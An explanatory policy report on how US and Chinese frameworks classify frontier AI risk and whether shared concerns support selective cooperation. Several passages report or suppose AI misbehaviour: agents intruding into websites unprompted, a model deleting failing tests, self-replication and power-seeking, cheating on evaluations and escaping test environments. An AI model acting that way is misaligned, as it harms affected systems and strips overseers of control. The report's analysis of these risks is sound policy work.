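# How US and Chinese views of frontier AI risk overlap, and whether the overlap supports limited cooperation

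## The risks in question and who speaks for each government

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their governments compete over the technology, but both warn that terrorists could use AI to make weapons, that criminals could use it to break into computer networks, and that AI systems could escape human control. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In Washington in September, they agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which draws on both governments' statements.

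The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a dispute over chip restrictions. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had released a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in any foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule was due to take effect on the day of the meeting, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In Shenzhen, Xi then called on the two countries to coordinate so that AI stays under human control. A day later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

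The rule and the talks can be consistent, because a government can want its rival to have weaker AI and also want the rival's AI not to go wrong. Bessent took roughly this line on CNBC, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. He separated the race for better AI from human control of military action, calling them "two very different" components. Beijing linked the two more closely. Its commerce ministry said the chip rule ran counter to what the two leaders had agreed, and its foreign ministry said the same, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Bessent's view implies that the two countries can act together on a danger whatever happens to chips, though each new chip rule would reduce the willingness to cooperate if the ministries mean what they say.

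### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the best of the large models that write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs. A face-recognition system is not frontier AI, however good it is, because it does only one job.

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and the system does what that person wants. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, gives the example of extremists using an AI system to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

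Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, a system told to make a company's software pass a set of tests might delete the tests that fail, even though nobody wanted that and no outsider interfered.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system could copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its operators shut down the original.

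Real incidents do not always fit under one term. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that in 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If nobody ordered the intrusions, they were misalignment, not misuse. They would count as loss of control only if OpenAI had been unable to stop the agents once it knew. The portal's owner cannot tell at first which of these an intrusion is.

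In its statements from late 2026, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what nearly everyone else calls AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term in September. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* contains both senses, using SI for AI in general and then quoting an essay by Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of the American company Meta, about machines a thousand times smarter than people.

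### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection against accidents, and security, meaning protection against adversaries. Chinese speakers can usually tell from context which is meant, but translators into English have to choose one word, and they don't all choose the same one.

English-language reports translated *anquan* differently in Xi's remark in Shenzhen, and even China's state media used both "safety" and "security". 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, gives the Chinese wording: the two countries should guard against AI *anquan fengxian*, "anquan risks", and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Reuters wrote "safety risks" in a report that appeared as The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). The Communist Party's English-language newspaper also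 wrote "safety risks", in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), wrote "security risks".

Whether the translation says "safety risks" or "security risks" changes what an English reader thinks Xi is offering. "Safety" suggests malfunctions and runaway systems, while "security" suggests hackers, spies and perhaps dependence on foreign suppliers. The clause about human control makes the safety reading more likely but doesn't rule out the other.

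Chinese officials also use the same word, *anquan*, well beyond AI safety in the American sense. The authorities released Framework 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, and *anquan* is both the "safety" in the framework's title and the "security" in the week's name. When the commerce ministry threatened to retaliate over chips, it vowed to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", a stock phrase that also uses *anquan*. So Beijing uses one word both for an area where it wants to work with Washington and for interests it is ready to defend against US action. Readers can infer little about a document from "AI safety" in its translated title. The harm named in the text (a weapon, a data leak, a forbidden political opinion, a machine that will not stop) is a much better guide.

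### Who speaks for China

The Communist Party leadership sets the direction, and Xi, who heads both Party and state, speaks with the most authority but gives the least detail. According to 聯合新聞網, the delegation he brought to Shenzhen included Cai Qi of the Party's Central Secretariat and Tang Fangyu, head of the Party's Central Policy Research Office, as well as the ministers of finance and foreign affairs.

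The details come from lower levels of the Chinese government. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Two bodies under the CAC released Framework 2.0: TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency centre. Universities, research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped them, so the framework is a fair indication of what Chinese specialists think but a weaker one of what the Party will enforce.

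China's foreign ministry announces what the leaders have agreed and answers reporters, but it does not seem to run the AI talks. On 8 October a Bloomberg journalist asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Vice-Premier He Lifeng probably has the answer. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names him as the Chinese lead and places the preparations inside the two countries' existing trade consultations. The commerce ministry speaks for China on chips.

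State-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and state-linked research institutes are only partly inside this system. Officials read the tests and arguments they publish, and the arguments sometimes later appear in policy, but these publications do not bind the government.

### Who speaks for the United States

Trump often speaks for the White House, though not always consistently. Under him, Bessent leads on relations with China and set up the AI dialogue with He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent and He Lifeng are both economic officials, and neither runs an AI laboratory, a regulator or an army.

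The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues export controls, including the November chip rule. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The bureau's announcement credited the text of the chip rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not Commerce. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split between agencies. Bessent had also publicly criticized Commerce for leaving a company under scrutiny for chip smuggling off a trade blacklist. He leads the talks with China and is also behind the newest restriction on it, while the government's own model testers work for a department he is at odds with.

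US states and companies matter more than their Chinese counterparts because Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. A 2025 California law, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The companies build and test the models and decide when to release them. But neither a governor nor a chief executive can commit the United States to anything in a negotiation with Beijing.

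Neither delegation in the Shenzhen list includes a defence minister, a general, or anyone from the CAC or CAISI. The list therefore lacks the officials who would have to turn "human control" into a military procedure or a technical test. It may be incomplete, however, and both presidents command their armed forces and could give them orders afterwards.

### A ladder of evidence

Evidence about what a government thinks comes in five grades. The table runs from the most binding to the least.

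| Rung | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law and regulation | What people and companies must do | The US chip rule; China's standards on labelling AI-generated content |
| Leaders' statements | What a head of state will say in public | The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 on nuclear weapons |
| Official non-binding frameworks | What officials and their advisers think worth preparing for | China's Framework 2.0 |
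| Company policies | What a developer promises, until it revises the promise | A laboratory's published conditions for releasing a model |
| Experts' statements | What an informed person believes | A think-tank essay |

A statement by one kind of speaker does not prove the position of another, because each commits to something different and faces different consequences for not keeping to it. Framework 2.0 warns of weapons misuse and loss of human control, but it is not binding, so it does not prove that Chinese companies must guard against runaway AI. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. The framework still matters because non-binding texts in China are often early drafts of binding ones. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards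 needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling have since come into force.

A text that both governments have released carries much more weight than an official's spoken account of what their leaders said in private. In Lima in 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this statement in writing and that the official Chinese summary echoed it. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI rests on Bessent's television interview, and VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains it.

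A single remark also doesn't settle what a leader thinks. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The Hong Kong reporter 張 (2026) recorded in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* that when NBC asked Trump what minimum limits he and Xi had in mind, he answered that they had not discussed definitions. Depending on which remark is quoted, Trump can appear to support regulation or to oppose all of it.

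Statements from less authoritative sources require the same care. Wang's essay on superintelligence is one executive's opinion, not Meta's policy. The two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 to preserve human judgment in military AI show only what he wants, since Congress has not passed them.

### Selective coordination

Selective coordination means joint or parallel action on a few named risks while competition continues elsewhere. Joint action needs both governments to take part. An alert line, for example, is useless unless somebody answers at the other end. Parallel action requires neither a treaty nor trust in the other government, because each acts on its own. Each could, for example, require a human decision before its forces launch an attack.

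Bessent described something close to this in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He named an alert channel, an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, and ways of keeping human judgment in command, and he added that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity research at the state-linked China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, has made a comparable argument, though as an expert rather than a government official. After the September summit, Li wrote in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* that the two countries need not avoid competition and should start from specific issues. Li's list of areas for cooperation is wider than Bessent's and includes research exchanges, the matching of technical standards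 and capacity-building.

One of two alternatives is a comprehensive treaty that would limit what both countries may build and let each check on the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while America led, and it is hard to see how inspectors could work under that condition.

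The other alternative is no contact. This would spare Washington the risk of giving away technical knowledge, and Beijing the awkwardness of cooperating with a government that is restricting its industry. But it would be a drawback in an emergency. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks what would happen if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, as OpenAI's agents got into the Australian portal. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

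Selective coordination avoids both problems only if the named risks can be kept separate from the rivalry. The Shenzhen meeting is some evidence that they can, since Xi spoke of coordination on AI three days after the chip rule came out. But Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing is cultivating Trump to stop further export controls. If she is right, a Chinese pledge to cooperate on AI may reflect a desire for chips as much as fear of the technology.

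## How Chinese official documents classify AI risk

China's most complete official list of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has issued an edition every September since 2024. It released the latest, Framework 3.0, on 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). All three editions list risks, then technical countermeasures, then measures for regulators and companies. The differences between editions show which dangers Chinese specialists came to take more seriously as AI systems went from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

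### Two categories in 2024, three since 2025

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) classifies 26 risks, thirteen as inherent in the technology and thirteen as arising from its application.

The inherent risks concern models, data and systems. A model may discriminate, state falsehoods as facts, fail in unfamiliar conditions, or reach its answers in ways nobody can trace. Attackers may steal a copy of it or feed it inputs designed to fool it. The data risks include unlawful collection, leaks, careless annotation and "poisoning", in which an attacker plants false material in the training data. The system risks include backdoors in software tools, attacks on computing infrastructure, and interruptions to the supply of chips and software, which the drafters blame on foreign export restrictions.

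TC260 grouped the application risks by where the harm falls. The cyberspace risks include illegal content, fake faces and voices that pass identity checks, office workers pasting secrets into a chatbot, and automated hacking. The real-world risks include failures in energy, finance and transport, as well as ordinary crime and weapons. The two "cognitive" risks are "information cocoons" (feeds that show people only what they already like) and propaganda campaigns against other countries. The last group, "ethical" risks, covers discrimination, upheaval in work and family life, and AI that escapes human control.

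The contents page of the committee's own English version of 1.0 has only two headings under risk classification. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* nevertheless attributes three categories to that edition, including derivative risks such as job losses, the electricity use of data centres, students' loss of creativity, and self-aware AI. Version 1.0 does list changes to employment and self-aware AI, but as application risks in the ethical group, and its risk list does not mention electricity or students' creativity. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates the third category to 2025. So does Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law in Beijing, in a state television interview published by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Geopolitechs was writing after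 2.0 came out and probably attributed the new categories to the old edition by mistake.

Framework 2.0 put AI's effects on society at large into this third category. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes entries on falling demand for labour, data centres' consumption of electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. The drafters also moved some older entries there, including the disruption of the social order. Sheehan and Singer, in their Carnegie study, point out that the passage on jobs had become much firmer. In 2024 TC260 had written vaguely of changing "views on employment", and a year later it wrote that labour was losing its value as a factor of production.

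TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three categories. Its English version calls the third one "secondary" in the list of risks and "derivative" in the list of countermeasures, though the Chinese term is the same in both places. The main structural change is that application risk now has separate entries for AI agents and "embodied" AI (robots and other machines that AI controls). Wen explains this change by saying that governments used to worry about real-world material flowing into the virtual world, whereas an agent's actions in the virtual world now affect the physical one.

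### Two meanings of "internal" and "external"

The Chinese word translated as "inherent" is *neisheng* (内生), literally "born inside", so some translators write "internal" or "endogenous". The distinction between Framework 1.0's two categories is technical. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (2026), an article in a Chinese engineering journal, Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues trace the risks of large language models to complexity inside the model and to the model's interaction with the outside world, and arrive at the same two categories.

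A risk can be inherent in this sense even when an attacker causes it. Poisoned data and planted backdoors are both on the inherent list because the weakness lies in the technology. The distinction between inherent and application risk therefore differs from the one between misalignment and misuse, though the two are easy to confuse.

In Chinese security policy, "internal" and "external" usually mean domestic and foreign. Xi's doctrine of "holistic national security", announced in 2014, pairs internal and external security in this sense. An article that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in September 2026 illustrates how AI risk is seen from this perspective. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, Chen named six risks, beginning with "hostile forces" that use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours. The second was cyberattacks, for which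 he cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the third was Chinese users typing sensitive information into foreign AI products. The other three were foreign technological monopoly, strain on the legal system, and the changing character of war. He did not list terrorists learning to make weapons or AI escaping control as separate risks.

A risk can be internal in one of these two senses, both or neither. A deepfake campaign run from abroad is an application risk and an external threat. A backdoor that a foreign spy hides in a software library is an inherent risk but also an external threat. When a Chinese company's chatbot invents a court ruling, the risk is both inherent and domestic. An English reader who sees "internal AI risks" in a translated speech therefore has to work out whether the speaker means faulty software or domestic problems.

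The difference also matters for cooperation. Two governments can discuss faulty software without accusing each other of anything, but the external threats Chen describes come largely from the United States and its companies.

### Loss of control, weapons knowledge and open-weight models

Three dangers that also worry American officials moved between the first two editions.

| Danger | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
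|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Application risk, ethical group; last of the 26 entries | Derivative risk; also part of a new governing principle and the first item in a new appendix |
| CBRN knowledge | Application risk, real-world group; shares an entry on dual-use technology with cyberweapons | Real-world threat, reworded as loss of control over weapons knowledge |
| Open-weight models | No entry of their own; a cyberspace entry covers flaws that spread when developers reuse a model | Explicit warnings about flaws that spread from open models and about criminals who retrain them |

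In 2024 TC260 wrote that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. In 2025 it kept nearly all of this wording and added a cause, a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence. It was also slightly more cautious, writing only that such a development "cannot be excluded".

The entry's standing changed far more than its wording. In 1.0, the matching section on countermeasures offered little beyond emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors. In 2.0, the committee made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles, which Jiang says was new. It also put human control at the top of an appendix on trustworthy AI. In a commentary the CAC published on its website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the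 logic of governance.

Framework 3.0 retains the principle. The 2024 entry had "in the future" in its title, but TC260 now writes in the new preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. The committee calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human prediction and control.

Chinese drafters use the phrase "loss of control" for several things, so counting how often it occurs is a poor way to measure Chinese concern. In one 1.0 entry, it means an industrial failure, such as a self-driving car that stops responding after an attack. In the 2.0 entry on weapons, it means the spread of dangerous knowledge to people who should not have it. The phrase has the meaning American researchers normally give it only in the entry on AI that competes with humanity for power.

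The entry on weapons also became more specific. In 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly lower the skill "non-experts" need to make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. (The list includes missiles but omits the radiological weapons in the American abbreviation CBRN.) In 2.0, the committee named extremists and terrorists as the likely users and described how AI might help them. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, some of which contains the basic science behind such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and passes them to the model before it answers. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training inevitably takes in such dual-use knowledge.

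Open-weight models are awkward for Beijing because Chinese developers have released so many of them with the government's general support. Framework 1.0 did not address them directly, warning only that flaws in a base model pass to the products built on it. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including the warning that they make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The proposed remedy was limited to having developers do more to assess how flaws spread. This may catch accidental defects, but it does not stop a criminal from downloading a sound model and retraining it for fraud.

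### How the framework grades a risk

Officials who must decide which of nearly thirty risks to deal with first need more than a list. Framework 1.0 only outlined a way to set priorities. In it, TC260 proposed that the authorities classify AI systems and register those whose computing and reasoning capacity passed some threshold, as well as those used in certain industries. Framework 2.0 has a rubric with three factors: the system's level of intelligence, the nature of the application and its scale. SESEC lists the five resulting grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

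Suppose a grid operator lets an AI agent reroute electricity across a province. The agent plans and acts by itself, so its level of intelligence is high. The application is critical infrastructure, and millions of households depend on it. All three factors raise the grade, plausibly to "major" or higher. If one school uses the same model to check arithmetic homework, only the level of intelligence stays high, and the grade might be "low" or "moderate". These grades are illustrations, since TC260 expects each sector's regulator, here energy and education, to adapt the rubric.

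The grade therefore depends heavily on how people use a model, which suits a government that already regulates by sector. This approach works less well for an open-weight model, because nobody knows on the day of release who will use it or for what. A model still in the laboratory has no application in the ordinary sense and no users outside the company, so its grade would have to depend entirely on its level of intelligence. Yet some Chinese officials now see danger at this stage. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, said on 1 September 2026 that frontier models needed particular vigilance because they might break out of test environments and attack real production systems.

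In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework, which is not a government document, covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks to society. It sets two kinds of threshold for dangerous capabilities. A model that crosses a "yellow line", which is an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a "red line", which marks an unacceptable risk, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

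The laboratory also tested models against these lines in areas including hacking, biological and chemical knowledge, manipulation, deception and self-replication. In its first report, published in July 2025, no model had crossed a red line, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Those results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but the method still applies, because testers can use it before anyone has decided what a model is for. The Shanghai framework shows that Chinese specialists have a workable capability test, but the framework is voluntary for developers, and Beijing has not committed to using the test.

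### The proposed countermeasures

Most of the remedies in the official framework are ordinary engineering and compliance measures. Developers should collect data lawfully, filter out false or biased material, make outputs easier to explain and label what AI has produced. Geopolitechs's summary of version 2.0 counts more than thirty instructions covering a system's life from research to everyday use, including one that developers should be able to roll a faulty model back to an earlier version. Jiang adds that the drafters want deepfake detectors used where governments publish information and courts collect evidence.

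For loss of control, TC260 proposed in version 2.0 of its framework that people should keep the final decision at critical stages of a system's operation. For extreme situations, it proposed "one-click control" and "circuit breakers", which cut a system off when its behaviour passes a set limit. A circuit breaker is sensible for an AI service that runs in a company's own data centre, but it could not cut off a copy that the AI had made of itself on outside computers, a scenario in the framework's own risk list. Nor can a developer switch off an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

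The main remedy for weapons knowledge is to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. Version 1.0 already proposed this, along with tracing the end use of AI systems. The reasoning in version 2.0 implies that this can only be a partial solution. A developer can remove a synthesis recipe, but a model that is useful to chemists must still be trained on chemistry. Filtering the training data also has no effect on documents that a system looks up afterwards, so the retrieval tools TC260 warned about would need their own filter.

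Framework 3.0 gives more practical advice on agents in an appendix of about fourteen pages in the English text. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, compares it to a personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and only the access its task requires, and a human approves its high-risk actions. When an agent is retired, the operator revokes its credentials and ends any processes it left running. Most of these steps are familiar from computer security, and a tester could check whether a company had taken them.

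CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Beijing relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American developer Anthropic has advocated. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun, whose research academy helped draft version 3.0 of the framework, as saying that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results and regulators should make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told the same outlet that some of the necessary tests were missing. He said China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails.

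Wang Zhiwei's remark is a useful reminder that risks and remedies are less tidy than the framework's tables make them appear. It also suggests that China has practical reasons to want better tests, which is relevant to any exchange of testing methods with Washington.

### From guidance to binding rules

None of the three editions is law. The American law firm Haynes Boone described the first as "non-binding yet helpful guidance" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. In his television interview, Wen said the third was not compulsory but that regulators could use it to assess companies. A Chinese company that ignores it breaks no rule, but might have to explain why at its next inspection.

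The intended audience matters because officials may tell foreigners what they want to hear. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers, although TC260 published English versions and presented 1.0 as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme. Framework 2.0 came out at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Framework 1.0 had also led to Chinese standards.

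By 2026 China was also using the framework in diplomacy. The day after 3.0 came out, reporters asked the foreign ministry about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill humanity. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), the spokesman Guo Jiakun pointed to the new edition and said that China took "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. Most of the text is advice useful only to engineers and regulators, so this diplomatic use doesn't make it insincere. The preface, which warns about self-improving AI, best suits a foreign audience, so it calls for a little more caution.

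China's binding rules have mainly addressed political content. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which apply to services open to the public, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. According to Sheehan and Singer, privacy, discrimination and the effects on workers have been secondary concerns. Chinese developers are therefore legally required to stop their chatbots from attacking the Party, but the document that advises them to fit a circuit breaker is not binding.

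The labelling standards now in force are the best evidence that the framework is a guide to future law, since TC260 had proposed both visible and hidden labels in version 1.0. The committee moved faster on grading. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI applications.

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. According to Outlook India, the policy requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and calls for users to keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first.

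The opposing view is that the framework mostly declares good intentions. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to write new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and that the annual editions let it keep its influence without doing so. Some later documents are also only advisory. TC260 issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications in May 2026, and the text describes itself as a "principle-based and reference technical document", according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The new standard on agent identity that OhmyNews mentions has the prefix GB/Z, which marks guidance in the Chinese system.

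Commentators have said more than once that a new version moves from words to practice. Geopolitechs called version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "operational manual". A year later, OhmyNews called 1.0 a map, 2.0 its legend, and 3.0 the "manual".

Labelling is a weaker precedent than it appears because labels help the authorities trace who made a piece of content, which the Party already wanted, and cost companies little. Rules against weapons knowledge or runaway systems would restrict what developers can build or release, at a time when Beijing is pressing for AI throughout the economy. The evidence so far suggests that entries will become binding where they serve content control or where the state can apply them to a product already on the market. Weapons knowledge in open-weight models meets neither condition, but agents meet the second, so the mandatory standard now in draft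 is the best available test of how far China will go.

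## How American governments and companies classify the same risks

No American document has the standing that TC260's framework has in China. The White House, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, two large states and the AI companies have each classified the risks of frontier AI for their own purposes, with different results. For example, California lists a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, while the testing body's mandate does not mention that risk.

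### The experts' classification

The nearest thing to a common list comes from scientists. More than a hundred experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out in February. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- Malicious use, which covers fraud and other crime with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
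- Malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks, which cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, such as people relying so heavily on AI that their own judgment weakens.

The experts sorted the risks by whether the harm comes from deliberate misuse, a system failure, or the effects of widespread use on society. Misalignment has no heading of its own and appears under loss of control, as one reason a system might act against its operators. The experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, but they list it alongside harms that have already occurred, such as fraud.

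The report does not bind any government, and both Chinese and Western scientists contributed to it. It is a convenient baseline for comparing the American lists because its categories do not depend on which country a model comes from.

### The federal government

The broadest federal statement is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). It has thirty headings under three "pillars" (innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security), and most of them concern winning the AI race. The plan spreads the risks across the pillars, with research on controlling AI under innovation, AI incident response under infrastructure, and tests of frontier models under diplomacy and security, next to export controls. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the plan includes several ideas from AI safety without using that term.

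Misuse gets the clearest treatment. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomes the plan's section on frontier models for recognising that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks", including cyberattacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points to the plan's concern with new biological and chemical threats and its proposal that CAISI lead the tests for them.

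The plan's treatment of control is narrower. It treats poor control as an obstacle to using AI, whereas the scientists' report treats loss of control as a danger to the public. The plan acknowledges that developers poorly understand how frontier models work inside. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, on the grounds that an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

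CAISI's mandate has a similar emphasis. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The same words appear in the current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency. It has renamed the centre to match the administration's vocabulary, but the evaluations discussed below came out under the old name.)

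The word "demonstrable" matters because a tester can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws or answers questions about pathogens, but nobody can safely demonstrate a complete loss of control. A tester can still look for behaviour that could contribute to it, such as a model deceiving its supervisors. The mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. In practice CAISI's interests are a little wider, since NIST also lists a post on the centre's research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Such cheating is a mild form of misalignment that can occur as easily in American models as in Chinese ones.

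CAISI cannot compel a company to submit a model. It tests American models under voluntary agreements, and its mandate includes resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that singles out AI models by their cyber capabilities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a classified benchmarking process for identifying these "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to them under a voluntary framework. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers or steal data. It states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of models.

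The administration had not published the voluntary framework by September, when a coalition asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). So outsiders could not tell how the government used its early access, or whether it looked at anything besides hacking.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord comes closer to addressing misalignment than the earlier federal texts. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length, the companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment. They named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats,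 as CAISI's mandate does. They also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clause that covers what a model does without orders. Over the preceding summer, companies had disclosed several such intrusions by their own agents.

These internal controls are the first of four layers in the accord. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass quite different audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no legal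 force, though its signatories say it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

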